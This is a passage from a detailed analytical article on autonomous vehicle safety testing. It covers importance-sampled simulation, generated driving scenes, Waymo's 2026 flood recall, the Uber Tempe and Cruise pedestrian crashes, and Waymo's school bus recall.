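| Real car: motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car: urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The estimate of the overall crash rate is better supported than the comparison between types of crash. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million simulations of the basic case in natural traffic, which at the reported rate would contain only about 37 crashes. The altered traffic produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million runs. They found that the weighted results also matched natural traffic by type of crash and speed of impact, but 37 crashes divided among several types can reveal only large differences.

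For the physical tests, a Lincoln MKZ drove around two tracks in Michigan. University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes this as mixed reality, with a real car and virtual traffic. The simulator sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, and the car's driving software, Autoware, braked or steered in response. The simulator then received the car's new position and adjusted the virtual traffic to it. This tested the planning software and the car's physical response to its commands, but not whether the cameras and lidar would have detected the other vehicles, because Autoware received their positions directly.

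The reductions of more than 100,000 times come only from these track tests, for which the researchers simplified the traffic model. With the detailed model, they expected to need around 10,000 laps even in the altered traffic, too many for a university group. Nobody drove the 25 million laps used for comparison. A reduction of about 1,000 to 2,000 times therefore better reflects what the method achieved with realistic traffic. The university's article gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline but a 99.99% reduction in its text, which would be a factor of 10,000.

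### When the altered traffic avoids a crash

Importance sampling gives the correct average over many test campaigns, but a single campaign can be badly wrong. In the van example, if the car also hits a cyclist once in a million passes, the true crash rate is two in a million. The testers didn't think of the cyclist, and their altered traffic produces that crash only once in a billion runs. In 20,000 runs, they will almost certainly see only the 100 or so crashes with children. They will report one crash in a million, half the true rate, and calculate a standard error of 10%.

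If the cyclist crash did appear, it would have a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 5%, roughly 25,000 times the true rate. The average over billions of runs is correct only because rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

A learning program can create this problem by itself. In the Michigan method, the network loses points for a crash, and it loses more if the crash has a large weight, because such a crash makes the estimate less precise. A network that learns only from traffic it generates can avoid this penalty by no longer producing that kind of crash. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability and otherwise followed natural behaviour.

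A common safeguard is to mix some natural traffic into the tests. The Michigan group's later test of crash rates, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), mixes natural behaviour with behaviour that a simplified model of the car predicts will be dangerous. Including natural behaviour limits the effect of wrong predictions. Yang, Xu and colleagues use a similar mixture in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) and state that it guarantees complete coverage of the failure states.

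That guarantee applies only to a test that never ends. If a tenth of the runs use natural traffic, a failure that occurs once in a million natural runs will appear among them once per 10 million total runs, on average. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30 million runs, unless the dangerous part of the mixture happens to include it. Using natural traffic for a tenth of the runs keeps every weight at or below 10, but it does little to reveal a failure that nobody has predicted.

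### Substitutes for a robotaxi

None of these experiments tested software from a deployed robotaxi. Koren and colleagues, Corso and colleagues, and Parashar and Fan all used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula with a handful of parameters. Naziri and colleagues tested research systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. Safa and colleagues ran Autoware in simulation, and Feng and colleagues ran it in a real car. Autoware is a complete driving system, but it isn't a robotaxi company's product. Kim and colleagues came closest with Apollo 7.0.0, but they tested a public release, not a car from Baidu's Apollo Go fleet.

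An operator can apply the same methods to its own software, but the failures will probably differ. A commercial robotaxi that watches people on the kerb won't repeat the mistake Koren and colleagues found. The time saved may differ too, because these methods often use a simple substitute for the car to predict which situations are dangerous. Yang and colleagues warn that tests chosen this way can work poorly on a car that drives differently from the substitute, so their method updates the predictions as results from the real system arrive.

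The Michigan results are encouraging on this point. The altered traffic trained with one model of an autonomous car also worked with another, still reducing the number of runs needed by a factor of about 1,000 without further training. A harder test would be a new release of commercial software with different weaknesses.

### Errors in the traffic model

Weights correct for the changes made to the simulated natural traffic, but not for errors that were already in it. If children step out from behind one van in 1,000, and the testers assumed one in 10,000, the true rate of these crashes is ten times their estimate, all else being equal. Running more tests would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not fix this mistake.

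Such errors are likely because the model has to be accurate about behaviour that rarely appears in recordings. The Michigan model also calculates each vehicle's next move from current positions and speeds, so a simulated driver who has waited behind the van for a minute behaves no more impatiently than one who has just arrived. This may matter little on a motorway, but on a street where drivers negotiate over a single gap, it could change how often one of them forces their way through.

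The group's methodology paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), acknowledges that a simulation can reproduce ordinary driving and still have the wrong rate of dangerous events. It proposes adjusting how often simulated drivers make various errors until the rates of different types of crash match real statistics as closely as possible. To make the calculation manageable, it assumes that the crash rate from each error is proportional to how often drivers make it.

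This works if one distracted driver is enough to cause a crash. If a crash requires two drivers to be distracted at the same moment, and they become distracted independently, doubling the rate of distraction quadruples the number of crashes. Matching the totals also doesn't show that each error has the right frequency, because too much distraction and too little speeding could together produce the right number of rear-end collisions. A robotaxi may handle distracted drivers well and speeding drivers badly, or the reverse, and its estimated crash rate would then be wrong even though the simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones.

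Leaving something out of the traffic model is worse than giving it the wrong frequency, because something that never appears in a run cannot be weighted. The 2023 experiment varied the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, which belong to two of the six layers the German projects used to describe a street. Feng and colleagues suggest using large recordings and expert knowledge to add other layers, such as weather. For each addition, they would need to know how often it occurs and how it changes other people's driving. Rain, for example, lengthens braking distances but also makes some drivers slow down.

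## Generated driving scenes and the flooded road in San Antonio

The Michigan simulations had no weather, and the car received the positions of other vehicles without having to detect them. A learned simulator can fill both gaps. It is a neural network, trained on recordings, that generates what a car's sensors would pick up in a given scene, including scenes that no car in the fleet has driven through.

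### From video to lidar

A simulator trained only on a fleet's recordings learns little about events the fleet hasn't encountered. Waymo (2026) therefore built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. According to *Genie 3*, a NeurIPS talk description, the model generates 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for minutes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings in the format of its own sensors. A video of an elephant, for example, contains no laser measurements, so the model has to infer the distance to each part of the animal.

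The simulation runs in a loop. The model generates a moment of camera and lidar data, the driving software responds, and the model generates the next moment from the car's new position. Engineers can change a scene in three ways, which the double-parked van can illustrate:

- Driving inputs send the car along a new path, for instance around the van when the recorded car waited behind it.
- Layout controls alter the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, so engineers can add a second child.
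- Written instructions change the weather or the time of day, or create an entire scene from nothing.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam or phone video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the scene comes from real footage.

The published evidence that the generated scenes are realistic consists of demonstration clips and interactive lidar views, with no measurements. A convincing test would recreate drives the fleet has recorded, then check whether the software detects the same objects and makes the same decisions in the recorded and generated versions. Learned simulators are hardest to check on rare events, which are what engineers most need them for. Waymo presumably has few lidar recordings of elephants, for example, so even good results on this test would leave the realism of the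 generated elephant uncertain.

### Traffic that ignores the car

A simpler kind of simulation replays a recording, or log. The software under test drives the car, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose the original car waited behind the van while an oncoming car went by. If the new software pulls out, the oncoming car carries on as recorded and hits it, although a real driver might have braked. A replay can also hide danger, because a pedestrian who jumped back from the original car will jump back at the same moment whatever the new software does.

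When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, its cameras need images of surfaces that the original cameras never recorded. Waymo reports that methods that only reconstruct the recording break down visibly when the new route differs too much, whereas its model generates the missing parts. The generated parts can be wrong even when they look plausible.

In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next, and other road users respond to them. Ghosh and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any simulation in which the car's own movements carry forward, whether or not other road users respond. They tested five planning programs with both replayed and responsive traffic. Four of the five looked more dangerous with replayed traffic. One learned planner had a collision rate of 52% with replayed traffic and 39% with responsive traffic. For the best planner, a hybrid of learning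 and rules, the rates were 4.7% and 1.6%. The five planners ranked in the same order by overall score with both kinds of traffic.

Responsive traffic isn't necessarily realistic. In these tests, the other drivers followed the middle of the lane and used the Intelligent Driver Model to keep their distance. They couldn't negotiate over a gap, force their way into a lane or obey a road worker with a flag.

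### Roadworks rebuilt from dashcam videos

Dash2Sim reconstructs real scenes instead of generating new ones. The main obstacle is that a single camera can't distinguish a small, near object from a large, distant one. Ghosh and colleagues matched each video with Google Street View images taken at known positions to work out the scale and the car's path. On a standard set of recorded drives, the median error in the path was no more than 10 centimetres, though a whole scene could be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map. The program then located the cones, barriers and vehicles in three dimensions.

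To find faulty reconstructions, the researchers replayed the original driver's path through each simulated scene. None of those drivers had caused an accident, so a low score on the replay probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. Of 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 and became the test set. The check needs no human labelling, but it can reject an accurate scene in which the driver had to brake hard or cross into the oncoming lane, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they most want to study such events.

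Removing all moving traffic raised the best planner's score only from 58 to 62, so the layout of the roadworks was the main difficulty. One learned planner improved on the 17-city test after training on roadworks from a single city, and data from ten cities gave it most of the gain. These results are encouraging evidence that training carries over from one city to another, but they don't show that training on roadworks helps with other kinds of trouble.

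Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset is similar in size, with 4,021 long-tail scenes from six cities, but Ghosh and colleagues class it as open-loop. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path for a recorded moment, and testers score it without letting the car follow it. Such a test could show that the software plans to drive into a flood, but not what the water would do to the car. Dash2Sim's scenes don't include floods either, because the videos show only daytime driving in good weather.

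### San Antonio, April 20, 2026

On April 20, 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain fell at San Antonio's airport and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its safety defect report to NHTSA, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt.

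This was the second such incident in the city. About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). The chronology in the recall report starts on April 20 and doesn't include the earlier incident.

Later on April 20, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to bar them from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions narrowed the ODD but did not change how a car responds to water. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall.

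The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the ADS, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, the vehicles might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. A defect shared by the whole fleet looks more like a design decision than a broken sensor, but Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. The Next Web, a technology news site, blamed the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water, but the recall report doesn't give that explanation.

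### What a simulated flood would have needed

Waymo had published a generated flood scene more than ten weeks before the San Antonio flood. Its announcement of the World Model, which came out on February 6 according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), includes a clip of a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant water with furniture floating in it. Waymo doesn't say in the announcement whether it used generated floods in its release tests, so the clip is not evidence of what those tests included or missed.

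A full simulation of the incident would need to include the water's appearance and depth, the forces on the car, and a rule for when to stop. Appearance was probably not the main problem in San Antonio, since the car detected the water.

Depth is harder because 5 centimetres of muddy water can look the same as 50. If the water is still, its surface is level, so a car with a map of the dry road's height can estimate the depth from where the water begins. On a road that drops 5 centimetres per metre, the water is 50 centimetres deep 10 metres past the edge. This method fails if the flood has washed part of the road away. The simulator also has to record the true depth, which a generated image doesn't provide, so that testers can tell whether driving on was a mistake.

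To see why the forces matter, suppose a car is a sealed box that weighs 2,200 kilograms and is 4.7 metres long, with a flat underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. Every 10 centimetres of water above the underside supports 800 kilograms. The tyres can resist a sideways force of up to half the weight they still carry. Water crosses the road at 2 metres per second and pushes on the submerged side with a pressure of ½ × density × speed², or 2,000 newtons per square metre.

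| Depth of water | Weight left on the tyres | Sideways grip | Push of the water | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1,800 kg | 8,820 N | 470 N | The car holds |
| 30 cm | 1,000 kg | 4,900 N | 1,410 N | The car holds |
| 40 cm | 200 kg | 980 N | 2,350 N | The water sweeps it away |

The exact depths would differ for real cars, because they leak and water also pushes on their wheels. But in a simulator that ignores the force of water on a car, the car would drive through 40 centimetres of fast water, and testers might count the run as a success. According to the description of the Genie 3 talk, the model can represent water. That may mean only that the water looks right, and Waymo's clips don't show whether it would push a two-tonne car realistically.

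Tests that count collisions with other road users can't be used to decide when a car should stop for water, because a car that drives slowly into a flood hits nobody and passes. One possible rule compares the harm from wrongly driving on with the harm from wrongly stopping. If losing a car in a flood is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for no reason, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1 in 1,000. Once a car has detected "potentially untraversable" water, the chance is probably above that threshold.

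Such a rule causes more unnecessary stops. In early May, a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin at water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A car that stops on a 40 mph road could also be hit from behind. That may be why the defect was limited to faster roads, though Waymo hasn't said why.

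A much cruder test could have revealed the failure described in the recall report. Engineers could have marked a stretch of simulated road as "potentially untraversable" and checked whether the car stopped before it. They would not have needed to simulate water realistically or calculate forces, but somebody would first have had to decide that slowing down was not enough.

### Floods that came before the warning

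Waymo's first recall report contained only the interim restrictions. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Nine days later, Waymo cars got stuck in floods in Atlanta. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the water had come before any flash flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the newspaper's journalists was in a car that got stuck three times, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours. By her account, the car entered one flooded road at normal speed. That points to a different failure from the one in San Antonio, because this car apparently either didn't recognise the water or misjudged its depth.

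Restrictions that rely on weather warnings don't help when a road floods before the warning arrives or when a water main bursts. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather. The company then suspended service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, or six, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

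Waymo later updated its software to detect floodwater better, changed how the cars navigate around it, and made its alerts respond faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). A spokesperson said in KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) that the company also audited flood-prone areas. Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September and by October was describing the problems as fixed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

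There is little public evidence to check that claim against. For a separate recall over construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists the software changes in the remedy. The flood recall does not seem to have an amended report of that kind.

The next known test came on November 18, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another became disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Several cars that couldn't get through the water caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

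A car that stopped at the edge of deep water may have obstructed the road even though the new software worked as intended, while one that drove in and stalled may have repeated the original failure. Engineers would need to know which happened, because a better estimate of depth could prevent needless stops in shallow water, but a car that drives into deep water has to stop sooner. Either way, Waymo had expected this storm, and its restrictions still left some cars on streets that flooded.

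## Two pedestrian crashes the designs had not allowed for

The car in San Antonio detected the water before it drove in, and the cars in two older crashes also detected the pedestrians before hitting them. In March 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), tracked a woman in San Francisco for more than half a minute, lost track of her after another car hit her, and then ran her over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before its final stop.

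### Tempe, March 18, 2018

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental ADS, approached at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted the movements of objects around the car. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and gave most objects a goal based on that label. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

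Whenever a label changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
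| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, and a line through her recorded positions would have shown this. But the software discarded those positions each time it changed her label. When a label did last for a moment, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

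The NTSB also found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a goal of crossing to people away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Adding "pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk" to a scenario catalogue might therefore not have exposed the fault, because the car could have braked repeatedly in a simulator that supplied the correct label.

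Uber had in effect listed pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks as a situation its cars would meet, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to respond. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. The company also trained operators for such crossings on a closed course, with motorised dummies.

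### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

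After the delay, the car was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking harder would reduce the speed of impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed, but to avoid the pedestrian, the car had to predict her path earlier. The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so going from no braking to full braking took 1.4 seconds. Within those limits, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, depending on whether it started from zero or added to the slight slowing already under way for a turn. With the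 faster build-up that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 to 24 mph.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British test on a closed track also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

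### The person in the driver's seat

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though its occasional checks had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

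People are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. The operator is therefore a poor substitute for missing software, especially in a situation the company expected its cars to encounter regularly.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

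The public test of these fixes was small. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing that December, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It reported no rise in false alarms, but that is weak evidence of how the software would have behaved at 45 mph. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

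### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the two reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

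The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
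| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over and drags her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

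### The first impact

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. But a simple calculation using Exponent's response times suggests that some drivers would have stopped in time and others would have hit her. The robotaxi covered about 23 metres between the two impacts. At 17.6 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 4.4 metres, so a driver who braked within about 2.4 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped short of her. Exponent cites response times of about 1.5 seconds for an obvious hazard straight ahead and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night.

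Once she had landed in the robotaxi's lane, the same braking would have been enough only if the car had responded within about 0.2 seconds. Its software took about half a second to command braking. Koopman argues that a computer with a full view of the scene could have responded in time. This is a fair criticism of an industry that advertises fast reactions, but identifying a tumbling body in a fifth of a second is difficult for software.

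As in Santa Monica, the speed of approach mattered more than the emergency braking. Cruise could more easily have reduced the danger several seconds earlier. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She then stood in the next lane with nowhere to go. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, she would have landed about 13 metres ahead of it, and it could have stopped in less than 6 metres, even with the same half-second delay.

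Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. Their reaction is understandable for this exact sequence, which required a pedestrian crossing against the signal, oncoming traffic that trapped her, a driver who didn't brake, and a throw in one particular direction. But the robotaxi could have slowed down for someone stranded in the next lane without foreseeing the throw. Koopman points out that the pedestrian could also have run back the way she came. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. An entry such as "a person is trapped in the next lane" would cover this sequence and many others.

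### Why the robotaxi moved again

Cruise had programmed the car to either stop where it was or pull over after a collision, depending on what it hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash.

Two errors set the car moving. The collision software worked out the point of impact from the object's track just before contact. The woman was lying so low that the lidar used for this could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and instructed the car to pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the instruction, but the edge of that lane was wrong on the map, so the software searched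 for another place to stop.

According to Exponent, it made no difference at this point whether the software had recognised her as a pedestrian, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The design already allowed for the car having hit someone, but it relied on a doubtful estimate of where that person was.

The car paused for about a twentieth of a second before it moved. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The ADS briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because the software treated the resistance from her body and the difference in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

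Exponent defends the robotaxi's performance before the first impact much more than its behaviour afterwards. It says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

### A person under the car

The dragging was foreseeable even though the events that led to it were not. Cars sometimes run people over, and roof-mounted sensors are poorly placed to detect someone lying close to the car. Four years earlier, the Tempe report had also documented a case in which Uber's SUV pushed the woman underneath it and carried her along until she came to rest 75 feet from the point of impact. Anyone designing a robotaxi's response to a collision could have used that report to consider what the car should do if someone was still under it when it stopped.

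Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect without mentioning a second car. In its description, the robotaxi could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". That also fits a person who has fallen off a scooter or collapsed in the road. A catalogue should include this situation and specify that the car stays put until someone has established that nobody is under it.

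Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so the chance that they would have had such a collision by then was between 5% and 39%. At the same rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have between about 2 and 21 such collisions a year.

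Once Cruise knew what to look for, it needed about three weeks of simulations and reviews of old driving data to estimate how often the fault would recur. The company already had the tools to study the problem before the crash, but it seems nobody had thought to look for it.

### How the dragging became public

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. Cruise met regulators that day and tried to show them the full video, but connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it. Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to NHTSA. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators.

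The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

The recall changed only the collision software. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still on October 2, but the remedy did not cover the approach to the crosswalk or the missed collision in the next lane. NHTSA also had two public reports of other incidents in which Cruise cars encroached on people in crosswalks. The update never had a long trial without safety drivers. Cruise restarted supervised driving on May 14, 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), but driverless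 service had not resumed by that December, when GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

### States that the car creates

A catalogue entry usually describes how a conflict begins, and its test ends with a collision or a miss. The calculation for the double-parked van, for example, ended when the car hit the child. After a collision, the car's software still has to choose what to do next, and the child may be in front of the car, beside it or underneath it. Where she ends up depends partly on how the car braked and steered, so nobody can predict this second situation from a list of starting conditions alone.

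Extending each of Waymo's 13,000 scenarios past the impact would multiply their number. It is easier to start from the car's next action, because after a collision a robotaxi can do only a few things, such as stay where it is, pull over or drive on. Analysts using STPA, a hazard analysis method, identify when each action would be unsafe. Pulling over is unsafe if someone is under the car, regardless of how they got there.

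The same question would have been useful in Tempe, where the software created two dangerous states. In one, it had no record of the past of an object that had been in view for seconds. In the other, for a full second, the car had detected an emergency but was not allowed to brake. A description of the road, the weather and a woman with a bicycle would not include either state.

A robotaxi that stays put after a collision can block the road. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly. He still thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision. A rule requiring this wait would seldom apply if it covered only impacts with people and unidentified objects. In Uber's test programme, 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved another vehicle hitting the test car. The rule would need exceptions, such as for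 a car that is on fire or has stopped on a railway crossing.

The rule also can't depend on the sensors detecting a person under the car, where their coverage is poorest. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes software that lost track of a pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, then began its next manoeuvre without considering that the car had probably just run someone over. A safer design would keep the person's last known position and prevent the car from moving until the software or a remote assistant had located them.

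## School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Cruise's engineers had not planned for a person under the car, but any designer of an American robotaxi knows that it will meet school buses. A bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. All 50 states require other drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Texas law also requires them to remain stopped. The rule addresses occlusion, since a bus hides the children who walk around it, and it works only if every car stays stopped.

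Legislators had therefore listed the situation and specified the response long before robotaxis existed. Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses in Austin 24 times between August 2025 and the middle of January 2026, by the school district's count.

### Around the front of the bus

The first incident to draw federal attention happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop sign.

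TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and sign were not visible from the car. A human driver coming from that side might not have seen them either, but would have seen children stepping off a school bus.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It knew of one incident, from a media report, but thought earlier ones were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. By December 5, Atlanta's public schools knew of six incidents, according to CBS News.

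### A courtesy that overrode the law

Also on September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists this as the first known case of a software fault. The report doesn't name a city, and in NHTSA's account the Atlanta car first came to a stop, so these may be two incidents.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

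Each function could have passed its own test. The car waits for a bus that the software predicts will stay put, and makes room for a city bus that is trying to leave its stop. The new predictions may well have been more accurate on average. The failure appears only when the software wrongly predicts that a loading school bus is trying to leave and the courtesy feature acts on that prediction.

An average can hide such an error. Suppose a new release lowers the share of wrong predictions from 5% to 4% across all road users, but raises it from 0.1% to 2% for school buses with the stop arm out. If these buses are one in 10,000 road users, the extra errors add only about 0.0002 percentage points to the overall error rate. Engineers would miss the problem unless they measured school buses separately.

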